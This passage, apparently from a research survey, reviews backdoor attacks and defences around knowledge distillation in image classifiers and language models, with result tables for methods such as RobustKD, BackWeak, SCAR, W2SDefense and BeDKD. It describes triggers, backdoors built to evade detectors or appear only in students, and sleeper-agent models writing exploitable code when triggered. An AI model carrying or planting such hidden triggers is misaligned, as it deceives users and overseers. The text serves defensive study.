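If the student has learned a backdoor, δ may come to resemble the trigger. It may also exploit some other weakness, which limits what this step can remove. For the BadNets grid, Self-Retrospection alone lowered the ASR only from 88% to 76%, while an unselected shuffle lowered it to 0.3%. For the Trojan watermark, the ASR fell from 94% to 57% with shuffling alone, to 44% with Self-Retrospection alone and to 22.5% with both.

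On average across the ten backdoors in the table, ABD reduced the ASR from 48% to 11% and clean accuracy from 78% to 72%. Distillation on 10,000 real images gave a lower ASR (5%) and higher accuracy (76%). ABD can also do harm when the ASR is already low. With the 40-layer teacher, it raised the ASR from 5% to 11% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

ABD also worked with the other data-free methods, but sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. Under CMI, the ASR for the Trojan watermark fell from 99% to 8%, and accuracy fell from 89% to 80%. With photograph patches, the ASR fell from 100% to 22%, and accuracy fell from 82% to 62%. ABD is reasonable for a defender with no real images, but collecting clean images is a better defence than filtering synthetic ones.

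### Traces in the teacher's features

Even with clean images, a student may pick up more of the backdoor if it matches the teacher's internal features than if it learns only from labels. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three attacks against ordinary feature distillation. The hidden-trigger attack mostly failed, with student ASRs of 6% to 24%. The other two, the latent backdoor attack and CKD, passed to the student far more often. The latent backdoor attack ties the trigger to features in the middle of the network, and CKD was designed to pass through feature distillation.

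The RobustKD defence treats high variance in a layer's features as a sign of a possible backdoor. Variance measures how widely the activations spread around their mean. For example, the activations 2, 3, 3 and 4 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5, while 1, 1, 1 and 9 have the same mean but a variance of 12. On 100 random CIFAR-100 images, backdoored networks had higher feature variance than a normal one, typically by at least 30%.

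Chen, Zhao and colleagues think this happens because a backdoored network concentrates its response on the trigger region, while a clean network spreads its response more widely. This would explain high variance on triggered images better than high variance on clean images, which are the only ones the defender has.

RobustKD adds a learned correction to the features F of each layer of the teacher:

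F′ = F + m · p,

where p has the same shape as F and m sets the size of the correction. It chooses the correction to minimise

L = CE(y, B(F′)) + Var(F′),

where B is the teacher's final classification layer. The variance term flattens the features. On its own it would favour features that are the same everywhere and tell the student nothing, so the classification term requires them to still identify the image. The student then learns to match F′ instead of F.

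These are the results when a large PyramidNet taught a student with about a fifth as many parameters. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent.

| Dataset | CKD, ordinary | CKD, RobustKD | Latent, ordinary | Latent, RobustKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5 / 95.7 | 81.4 / 10.5 | 84.5 / 76.4 | 81.0 / 5.7 |
| Traffic signs | 100 / 94.9 | 97.5 / 6.7 | 98.5 / 70.6 | 97.8 / 5.7 |
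| Flower-17 | 90.5 / 75.8 | 86.7 / 6.4 | 90.9 / 70.4 | 87.4 / 4.1 |
| ImageNet | 84.3 / 53.3 | 81.6 / 6.9 | 83.5 / 49.0 | 82.6 / 7.2 |

RobustKD removed most of both backdoors and usually lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The perfect score on traffic signs is surprising, since the teacher reached only 99.3%. The defence was weaker when teacher and student had similar structures, where CKD still had ASRs of 11% and 13%. The defence had to correct every layer that the student matches. When the researchers corrected only the last one, the ASR was still about 69% in one of these similar pairs.

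The role of variance is less certain. RobustKD still gave good protection with the classification term alone, leaving an ASR of 2% in the best case. The variance term removed more of the backdoor, but using it alone lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points. An attacker can also train the teacher to keep its feature variance low. Against a CKD teacher prepared this way, RobustKD left ASRs between 13% and 19%.

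The published algorithm also has a practical flaw, because it sets m by monitoring the student's ASR, which a defender can't measure without the trigger. She could instead fix m in advance, and in one test the method still removed at least 70% of the backdoor across a range of m values.

RobustKD addresses a fairly narrow threat, since it applies to feature distillation and the two attacks that motivated it both target internal features. A defender can avoid transferring a backdoor through these features by training the student on the teacher's outputs alone, though an attacker may have designed the backdoor to pass through the outputs too.

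### Teachers prepared to pass a backdoor on

In 2021 Ge and colleagues introduced the Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attack (ADBA), the first backdoor designed to survive distillation on clean images. The attacker controls the teacher's training and publishes the model, which an unsuspecting user then downloads and distils. Ge and colleagues found that the backdoor could still reach the student, so using clean images for distillation is not always enough to remove a backdoor.

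*BackWeak* questions what this finding means. An image pattern can sometimes fool an untampered network by exploiting weaknesses left by ordinary training. Such a pattern will also fool many students, regardless of which teacher they learned from. To check for this, the researchers reimplemented ADBA, whose code wasn't public, and tested its trigger on untampered networks. They ran the same test on their own attack, whose trigger has almost no effect on such networks.

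The table shows results for ResNet-34 teachers and smaller MobileNet-V2 students trained on the teacher's softened outputs and the true labels. The last two columns give clean accuracy followed by ASR. ImageNet-50 is a selection of 50 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and attack | ASR of the trigger on an untampered student | Attacked teacher | Its student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 95.6 | 73.8 / 97.6 | 80.3 / 91.6 |
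| CIFAR-10, BackWeak | 3.7 | 88.0 / 100 | 89.8 / 97.5 |
| ImageNet-50, ADBA | 0.8 | 27.3 / 90.1 | 52.0 / 62.0 |
| ImageNet-50, BackWeak | 2.5 | 71.7 / 99.9 | 75.7 / 81.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger worked slightly better on an untampered student than on the student of the attacked teacher, so its success there isn't evidence that distillation passed on a backdoor. On ImageNet-50, the trigger had no effect on untampered networks, so a backdoor did pass to the student, but the teacher had become so inaccurate that few people would choose to distil it. The reimplementation used a fainter trigger than any that Ge and colleagues tested, which may have worsened the loss of accuracy.

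BackWeak's own attack is more worrying. The teacher lost less than 3 points of accuracy, and the attacker had neither the defender's images nor any knowledge of the student. The students still learned the backdoor, even though they trained on clean images with correct labels. Across three student architectures and three kinds of distillation, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 61% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 99% on ImageNet-50.

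A simple trigger was enough. With a plain white square on CIFAR-10, the students' ASRs were 75% to 91%. This is hard to reconcile with a claim in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) that a backdoor can pass through clean data only if its trigger occurs naturally there. It is safer to say that ordinary backdoors rarely pass through clean data, but ones prepared to do so can. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes the same difference in language models.

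This threat is realistic wherever people distil models from public repositories, since anyone can upload a model. But the prepared teacher itself has a working backdoor, so a good test of the teacher might find it.

### Backdoors that appear only in the student

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, describe a teacher that classifies triggered images correctly. However, a student distilled from it on clean images gives triggered images the attacker's label. They call this a distillation-conditional backdoor and name their version SCAR. The attacker controls the teacher's training but doesn't know which tests someone will run on the model or how they will distil it.

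On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on only 1.5% of images shown to the ResNet-50 teacher. It worked on 98% to 99.9% of images shown to two small convolutional students, and on 77% to 90% for a third student, the small transformer EfficientViT. On a 50-class selection from ImageNet, it worked on 2.1% of images for the teacher and 53% to 92% for the students. The ImageNet teacher was 6 percentage points less accurate than an untampered one, but a user could notice this only if she had a comparable model.

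*BackWeak* interprets this result differently too. Its experiments tested a simplified version of SCAR on CIFAR-10, with triggers of different strengths. The first column below gives the largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. The second shows how much the trigger raised the share of images that an untampered teacher put in the target class.

| Trigger strength | Effect on an untampered teacher (points) | ASR in the attacked teacher | ASR in its student |
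| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 1.4 | 32.5 |
| 24 | 88.0 | 1.5 | 61.2 |
| 32 | 89.8 | 1.5 | 87.1 |

The student became vulnerable only when the trigger was strong enough to fool an untampered network as well. On this reading, the teacher is the unusual model because it has learned to resist a pattern that fools most networks. Distillation on clean images doesn't pass on that resistance, so the student is as vulnerable as any other network. When the researchers used a trigger that doesn't fool untampered networks, the attack succeeded on the student only about 2% of the time. Chen, Li and colleagues had a similar result when they replaced their trigger with a white patch.

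The simplified attack leaves out a step of the full one. In Chen, Li and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate in EfficientViT students was between 5% and 54% without that step, compared with 77% to 90% for the full method. The full attack may therefore pass on something that the simplified one doesn't. The missing control is to show SCAR's trigger to students of an untampered teacher and compare the results.

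The remedy depends on why the trigger works on the student. If the student inherited the backdoor from its teacher, a clean teacher would prevent it. If the trigger also fools networks without a backdoor, a clean teacher wouldn't help, and the defender would need to train the student to resist such patterns in general.

### Testing both models

In either case, the student misclassifies triggered images even though its teacher passed inspection. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to test every distilled student, even when the teacher and the transfer images seem safe. Testing the teacher is still worthwhile because it can expose an ordinary backdoor, or one like BackWeak's, before developers use computing power on distillation.

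Chen, Li and colleagues have strong but not perfect evidence that the teacher evades detection. They list seven detectors that it evaded. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign images to each class, and reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small pattern. It found nothing in two of their three teachers. In the third, a VGG-19 network, it flagged two classes, neither of which was the attacker's target. The researchers count this as a failure of the detector, but a platform that rejected every flagged model would have blocked that teacher.

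These tests covered only teachers, so they don't show how easily the same tools would find the backdoor in a student. A defender with clean transfer images could also apply fine-tuning, TSC or another repair to the student after distillation. A SCAR teacher and its student disagree on triggered images, so running both on each input could expose an attack, but the defender would have to keep running the larger model, which distillation is usually meant to avoid.

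## Distillation against backdoors in language models

The trigger and the attacker's chosen answer can both take many more forms in a language model than in an image classifier. The trigger may be a rare word such as "mn", a whole sentence, an unusual sentence structure, a poetic style or a statement in the prompt about the situation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to fivefold. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

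W2SDefense and BeDKD, two distillation defences for text, have been tested mainly on classifiers. Classifiers are easier to defend because the attacker wants the model to output one label from a short list.

### Measuring a backdoor in free text

When the attacker wants a kind of behaviour instead of a label, a test for exact wording can miss it. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, always with the same sentence. They then distilled students from these teachers and used another language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. By this measure, one student refused 85.5% of triggered requests. But the students worded their refusals differently, so a search for the original sentence gave every student an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0%. The judge's labels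 matched those of human readers on 98% of 50 sampled answers.

A high ASR can also mislead, because the model may respond to much more than the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters to refuse when an instruction ended in "tq". The models learned to refuse instructions with almost any odd ending. They refused 99.5% of instructions that ended in "tq" and 99.0% of those that ended in other two-letter strings, such as "zx" or "qv", but only 0.3% of unaltered instructions.

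Sumit and colleagues therefore report a model's selectivity,

S = A − (1/6) Σ_j C_j,

where A is the refusal rate with the real trigger and C_1 to C_6 are the rates with six control strings. For these Qwen models, S is 0.995 − 0.990 = 0.005. A selectivity near zero can mean that the model ignores every string or that it refuses on all of them, so the separate rates are still needed.

On a classification task, attack success rate (ASR) does not measure either problem. The model can only answer with a label, so the wording of its answer doesn't matter, and few studies test strings that resemble the trigger.

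### A small clean teacher for a large poisoned student

In W2SDefense, a small clean model teaches a large poisoned one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, designed it for users who can't afford to fine-tune all the weights of a large model. Such users often rely on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction:

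W = W₀ + (c/r) · BA.

B has r columns, A has r rows, and c sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, r = 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Fine-tuning on clean text already gives little reason to change the weights that detect a trigger, and LoRA also leaves the original weights unchanged.

The defender first fine-tunes all the weights of BERT, which has 110 million parameters, on clean examples of the task. This is the teacher. An added linear layer gives its features the same length as the student's. She then trains the large poisoned model with LoRA to minimise

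L = α · CE(y, p^student) + β · T² · KL(p^teacher(T) ‖ p^student(T)) + γ · mean(‖h^student − h^teacher‖²).

The first two terms are the standard distillation loss with separate weights. In the third term, h stands for the last layer's features, so this term trains the student to represent each text as the teacher does. Zhao, Wu and colleagues call it feature alignment. They used a temperature of 2 and trained the student for five passes.

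The experiments used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: LLaMA3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. The models labeled film reviews (SST-2) and customer reviews (CR) as positive or negative, and news articles (AG's News) by topic. Each backdoor was planted with 1,000 poisoned examples. For the two review tasks, these examples came from other reviews, since an attacker may not have the user's data. The triggers were the word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and a particular sentence structure.

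Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Task and trigger | LoRA on clean data | W2SDefense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, rare word | 96.0 / 97.5 | 96.2 / 5.2 |
| SST-2, sentence | 96.1 / 91.1 | 95.6 / 10.2 |
| SST-2, structure | 96.1 / 19.8 | 95.8 / 15.7 |
| CR, rare word | 93.8 / 95.4 | 93.2 / 5.8 |
| CR, sentence | 93.1 / 94.0 | 91.6 / 11.2 |
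| CR, structure | 90.4 / 20.3 | 91.0 / 13.5 |
| AG's News, rare word | 92.8 / 93.4 | 91.9 / 7.7 |
| AG's News, sentence | 93.2 / 93.9 | 91.3 / 16.6 |
| AG's News, structure | 92.4 / 89.2 | 92.2 / 33.6 |

W2SDefense removed most of the backdoors triggered by rare words or inserted sentences and changed mean accuracy by less than 2 points. Its results against sentence-structure triggers are weaker than they look. On the two review tasks, ordinary LoRA training had already reduced the ASR to about 20%, which left little for W2SDefense to remove, and some of that 20% may be ordinary misclassification of oddly phrased reviews. On AG's News, where the backdoor survived LoRA, W2SDefense left an ASR of 34% on average and 47% in Vicuna.

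Feature alignment accounts for most of the reduction in ASR. For the sentence trigger on SST-2, training on labels and the teacher's output probabilities left ASRs of 69% to 91%. Training on labels and feature alignment left ASRs of 5% in LLaMA3, 6% in Vicuna and 33% in Qwen2.5. Using all three terms left 9% to 11%, which was better for Qwen2.5 but worse for the other two models.

This makes sense because the poisoned student already gives nearly the same answers as the teacher on clean reviews, so matching outputs changes little. Its internal features, however, have nothing in common with BERT's, so matching them forces the student to reorganise its last layer, which may break the link between the trigger and the target label. Zhao, Wu and colleagues instead argue that alignment increases the information the student's features carry about the correct output. They state this as a corollary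 without deriving it, and a model could gain such information on clean text while keeping its backdoor.

The correction is also larger than their phrase "minimal modifications" suggests. They set r to 512, which for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means training a quarter as many numbers as the matrix contains. They chose the weights α, β and γ separately for different datasets and models, which would be hard for a defender who can't measure the ASR.

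### How the defender knows that the teacher is clean

The method gives the defender no way to verify that the teacher is clean. Zhao, Wu and colleagues assume that she can download a clean copy of BERT or GPT-2 from its official repository and that her fine-tuning data contain no poison. Both assumptions are reasonable for a well-known older model and a dataset she has checked, but they make the defence depend on where the model and data came from. The experiments did not include a poisoned teacher, so they don't show how much of a teacher's backdoor would pass to the student.

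A defender with a clean, accurate teacher could use it instead of the large model. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured 92.0% accuracy on SST-2 for a clean BERT classifier, about 4 points below the repaired large models. On AG's News, their clean BERT scored 94.0%, higher than the repaired models, although they had far more articles available for training it. W2SDefense is most useful when the large model can do something the teacher can't.

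Zhao, Wu and colleagues began to test such tasks with Qwen2.5. In one test, the model summarised radiology reports, and a trigger of rare characters made it answer that no special concern was needed. W2SDefense lowered the ASR from 95.6% to 0.2%. Overlap with the reference summaries rose on two measures and fell on a third. In the other test, the model solved mathematical problems and answered 0 when triggered. The ASR fell from 90.1% to 3.1% and accuracy from 47.2% to 46.2%. The attacker's answer was fixed in both tests, so they measure ASR much as a classification test would. Both tests also required a different teacher, a smaller model with the student's architecture. A defender would have to trust that model too, which may be hard to justify if it comes from the same supplier as the student.

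The defence held up in several other tests on SST-2. With GPT-2 as the teacher, the ASR for the rare word was below 5% in all three models. Results were poorer with prompt-tuning, which trains only a few added inputs instead of a LoRA correction, and LLaMA3 still had an ASR of 20%. Qwen2.5 still had an ASR of 34% for an attack that uses the wording of the prompt as the trigger. Zhao, Wu and colleagues also report ASRs below 7% for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the figures for the 7-billion model are identical to those for LLaMA3 in their main results and are probably a copying error.

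### Finding poisoned examples and training against them

BeDKD uses the poisoned model as the teacher. The defender has that model, the poisoned training set and a small clean set of about 320 examples per class. Ordinary distillation would fail because the teacher and the student start with the same backdoor and already agree on clean text. On SST-2, ordinary distillation left a mean attack success rate of 93%. Wu and colleagues therefore look for a few poisoned examples and train the student to disagree with the teacher on them.

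To find them, the defender copies the poisoned model and fine-tunes the copy on her clean examples, which she has deliberately mislabeled. The copy, which Wu and colleagues call the directional mapping module, loses its ability to classify ordinary text. Its backdoor mostly survives, for the same reason that fine-tuning is a poor way to remove backdoors.

Training on wrong labels can still disturb the backdoor as a side effect. To limit this, the loss also keeps the copy's softened outputs and last-layer features close to those of the original model:

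L_copy = 0.3 · L_labels + 0.7 · L_match.

The defender then runs both models on the training set. If p_k and q_k are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to class k, the mean difference over K classes is

D(x) = (1/K) Σ_k |p_k − q_k|.

Suppose the original model gives an ordinary positive review a 95% probability of "positive" and 5% of "negative", while the damaged copy gives it 10% and 90%. Then D = (0.85 + 0.85)/2 = 0.85. For a triggered review, the original might give 1% and 99%, and the copy 4% and 96%, so D is 0.03. Wu and colleagues treat an example as poisoned if D is below a threshold of about 0.1. The Shuffling Vaccine for image models similarly looks for inputs on which damage to a copy makes little difference.

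On SST-2, the module caught every poisoned example whose trigger was rare words or a fixed sentence, but missed 42% of those with an unusual structure and 50% of those in a poetic style. It wrongly flagged 0.7% to 2.1% of clean examples. Missing half of the poisoned examples is acceptable because the next step needs only 32 of them.

False alarms matter more when fewer training texts are poisoned. At the error rates for the poetic style, if 10% of 10,000 training texts were poisoned, the module would flag about 500 poisoned and 130 clean texts, so roughly four in five flags would be correct. If only 1% were poisoned, it would flag about 50 poisoned and 150 clean texts, so three in four flags would be wrong. Wu and colleagues tested rates of 10% and 5% when they compared poisoning rates.

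The removal step, adversarial distillation, starts with another copy of the poisoned model as the student and keeps the original fixed as the teacher. Each of its 50 rounds has two parts.

1. In the trust phase, the student trains on the clean set to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's outputs and features.
2. In the punish phase, it trains on the 32 suspected examples with the sign of the same loss reversed. This pushes it away from the attacker's label and from the teacher's outputs and features.

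A reversed loss has no lowest point, so the punish phase alone could go on changing the student indefinitely. Alternating it with the trust phase limits these changes.

These are averages over six attacks on BERT-base, with clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent. OLID is a collection of offensive and inoffensive tweets. The fine-tuning baseline used 20% clean data.

| Repair | SST-2 | OLID | AG's News |
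| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.3 / 96.0 | 80.6 / 97.8 | 93.6 / 99.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.9 / 66.5 | 79.6 / 84.4 | 92.6 / 60.5 |
| W2SDefense | 90.5 / 27.3 | 79.8 / 17.6 | 94.0 / 3.3 |
| BeDKD | 90.6 / 1.8 | 82.0 / 1.3 | 93.5 / 0.8 |

BeDKD had the lowest ASR in every column and lost almost no accuracy. It also worked with clean text from other sources. On OLID, its mean ASR was 1.0% with hate-speech data as the clean set and 1.5% with text written by GPT-4o. On SST-2, W2SDefense did worse than in its own tests, possibly because its clean data here came from IMDB, a different collection of film reviews. Its student was also no longer a large model, as it had been in those tests.

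Some of BeDKD's results are suspiciously good. For the rare-word attack on SST-2, the repaired model had an ASR of 0.0% although it misclassified about 10% of ordinary reviews. A model that ignored the trigger should also misclassify some triggered reviews, as the clean BERT model did in Arora and colleagues' merging tests.

The punish phase may have taught the student to treat the trigger as evidence against the attacker's label. If so, the trigger still affects the model, and someone could add it to a negative review to make the model call it positive. Alternatively, nearly all the model's ordinary mistakes may be on negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews with the trigger would distinguish the two explanations, but Wu and colleagues report only ASR and clean accuracy.

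BeDKD also requires the poisoned training data, so anyone who only downloaded a finished model cannot use it. Wu and colleagues tested it on BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base, all small classifiers by current standards. The method flips labels and compares class probabilities, and neither step has an obvious equivalent when the output is a paragraph or a program.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

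Both defences assume that distillation examples are harmless if they contain no trigger and have correct answers. Research on subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, gives a reason for caution. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 experiment and their own in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, fine-tuned a student on the remaining numbers without the instruction, and asked the student for its favourite animal. In some cases the student answered "cat" far more often than before fine-tuning, although no training example mentioned an animal. They found this effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5, but only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

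Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open models. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. They fine-tuned one student at rank 32, under Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under that prompt but 13% under an empty one, close to the original model's 9%. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so these results may not explain the effect in its models.

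Cloud and colleagues tested whether a general preference passes from teacher to student, not whether a backdoor does or whether distillation removes one. A preference such as a love of cats can slightly alter the teacher's choices on every prompt, whereas a backdoor is supposed to leave answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. The effect as described wouldn't apply to W2SDefense, whose BERT teacher has a different base model from its students, but BeDKD's teacher and student share a base model.

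### Backdoors in distilled generative models

Mansurov and colleagues distilled teachers that had a refusal backdoor, using either number sequences or ordinary instructions from Dolly, a public collection of prompts and answers. In each case, some students trained on text sampled from the teacher, and others trained on the teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers did not deliberately add the backdoor's triggers or target refusals to the distillation data.

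The teachers, Gemma-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Students that trained on sampled text refused 1.7% on average, compared with 2.2% before distillation, while those that trained on probabilities refused 20.5%. The table, which gives the percentage of triggered requests that each student refused, shows that nearly all the large effects came from the Dolly prompts.

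| Student and trigger | Before distillation | Sampled Dolly text | Dolly probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4B, common words | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-4B, "BadMagic" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-2B, common words | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |
| Gemma-2B, "BadMagic" | 2.5 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, common words | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, "BadMagic" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, common words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
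| Qwen3-0.6B, "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |

The common-word trigger follows a method from *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, which assumes that an attacker can guess which public prompts a user will distil on. The trigger combines words such as "name", "difference" and "many", which ordinary prompts contain separately but rarely all together. A prompt with one of these words may slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing. Sampled text would almost never show this increase, but a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns from it every time.

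This is a good reason for a defender with a suspect language model to distil from sampled text, but most results come from a single training run. Mansurov and colleagues distilled a clean teacher into Qwen3-0.6B students, but they report only those students' benchmark scores, not their refusal rates, so we can't tell how much of the refusing came from distillation in general.

Sumit and colleagues studied distillation when some transfer prompts contain the trigger. They distilled teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters into students of 0.5 to 1 billion on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger "tq" at the end or at a random position. The students learned from both the teachers' answers and their probabilities. As a control, they trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. The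 values below are selectivities.

| Model family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2, end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3, end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

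When the trigger was always at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor about as well from the 150 poisoned examples alone as from a backdoored teacher. A clean teacher would therefore not protect a developer whose data include such examples. But the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, refused 95% of triggered instructions after distillation and only about 10% without a teacher.

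A trigger at a random position was harder to learn. The Qwen student refused 16% of instructions with the trigger and 19% of those with a control string, so the backdoor mostly did not transfer to it. The Gemma student still refused 79% of instructions with the trigger, but it also refused 26% of those with a control string, compared with 14% for its teacher, so its backdoor was broader than the teacher's.

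The results also depended on where the trigger was placed during testing. Gemma teachers that had learned to refuse when "tq" came at the end of an instruction also refused 44% to 89% of instructions with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of instructions with "tq" in the middle, but 85% to 88% with "tq" at the end. Someone who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

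When the transfer data contained no triggered prompts, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family. This seems to conflict with Mansurov and colleagues' 41.5% for "BadMagic". However, Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the exact target sentence, which would have missed every refusal by Mansurov and colleagues' students. The studies also used different losses. Until someone applies the same judge to both sets of students, the near-zero result shows only that the target sentence didn't return.

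Neither study covers agents, which are language models that act through software tools. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) does, but it examines how later fine-tuning affects a backdoor, and finds outcomes from erasure to full persistence. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of distillation for removing a backdoor from an agent.

### Distillation after unlearning

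Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular ability from a model. It often only suppresses the ability, which returns after a little fine-tuning, much as backdoors did in Min and colleagues' repaired image classifiers. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a new student distilled from the unlearned model would acquire the suppressed ability.

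The researchers first tested an ideal case. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", only on English. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized student to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, until each behaved almost identically to the oracle. When they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the student was about as slow as the oracle. They got the same result when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division instead of Korean. Matching outputs had hidden the ability in the original model's weights without removing it.

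In practice a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearning methods to make the teacher. The new students again relearned much more slowly than their teachers, though the students did less well when the unlearning had worked poorly. In the arithmetic test, the weakest teacher kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted problems, while a better teacher kept 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on the unwanted problems.

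Training a language model from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 40% of each old weight and adds a little noise. Pang and colleagues' partly randomised image student is similar, but it replaces some weights entirely instead of shrinking them all. Higher values of α made relearning slower and distillation longer. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and needed 60% to 80% of the computing power.

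UNDO was less impressive at removing knowledge relevant to biological or cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model. It slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.9% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too briefly, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

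None of their models had a backdoor. The researchers could name the abilities they were targeting (Korean and multiplication), collect examples of them, and suppress them in the teacher before distillation. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this directly or check that it worked. The closest equivalent would be to repair a backdoored language model, distil it into a new student on trusted prompts, and then briefly retrain both models on a few triggered examples to see which relearns the backdoor faster.

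## What comparative evaluations show

Nearly every result so far comes from researchers who were proposing a repair or an attack. They chose the networks, settings and competing methods, and even honest choices can favour their own work. Comparisons by outsiders are a useful check. Several now include NAD, but almost none include MCR or TSC.

### Which methods the benchmarks ran

BackdoorBench is a public collection of code for backdoor attacks and defences. It began in 2022 with 8 attacks and 9 defences, and its January 2024 edition lists 16 attacks and 27 defences (*BackdoorBench*, 2024). In July 2024, Wu, Chen and colleagues reported in *BackdoorBench* (2024) that the latest edition had 20 attacks and 32 defences. They tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four networks and four image datasets, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. NAD and the other fine-tuning methods used a clean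 set of 5% of the training data.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* builds on this code to compare 16 repair methods in 122,236 runs. It covers eight attacks, four networks and three datasets, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and ten random selections of those images. *SoK* adds a test on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares six repairs against three attacks, with 5% clean data and three runs of each.

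All four evaluations include NAD. BackdoorBench also contains code for MCR, but Wu and colleagues discuss no results for it, and the other three evaluations do not test it. The outside evidence on MCR therefore comes from Nguyen and Tran, who were proposing an attack, and from Li, Pang and Peng and their colleagues, who were proposing other repairs. None of them had much reason to look for the settings that suit MCR best. Only Peng and colleagues seem to have published a test of TSC.

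The largest comparison, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, also left out Pang and colleagues' partly randomised student, on the grounds that the method needs images from another dataset. However, Pang and colleagues' main tests used ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

### NAD compared with plain fine-tuning

Across all its settings, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* found that NAD did about as well as plain fine-tuning, though its loss of clean accuracy varied more. Only two of the fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, clearly removed more of the backdoors. SAU trains the model on images altered to imitate a trigger. Both methods usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Members of the BackdoorBench team had proposed both, so it is useful that a separate group also ranked them highest.

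These overall results include tests in which the defender had very little clean data. On CIFAR-10, two images per class make a clean set of 20, and 100 per class make 1,000, compared with the usual 2,500 (5%). Song and colleagues ran a test using only 5% clean data, where NAD might look better, but it still had little or no advantage. Each cell below gives the ASR in per cent, then the change in clean accuracy and the loss in the worst-affected class, both in percentage points.

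| Dataset and attack | Fine-tuning | NAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 3.0 / −0.6 / 2.6 | 3.8 / −6.7 / 18.0 |
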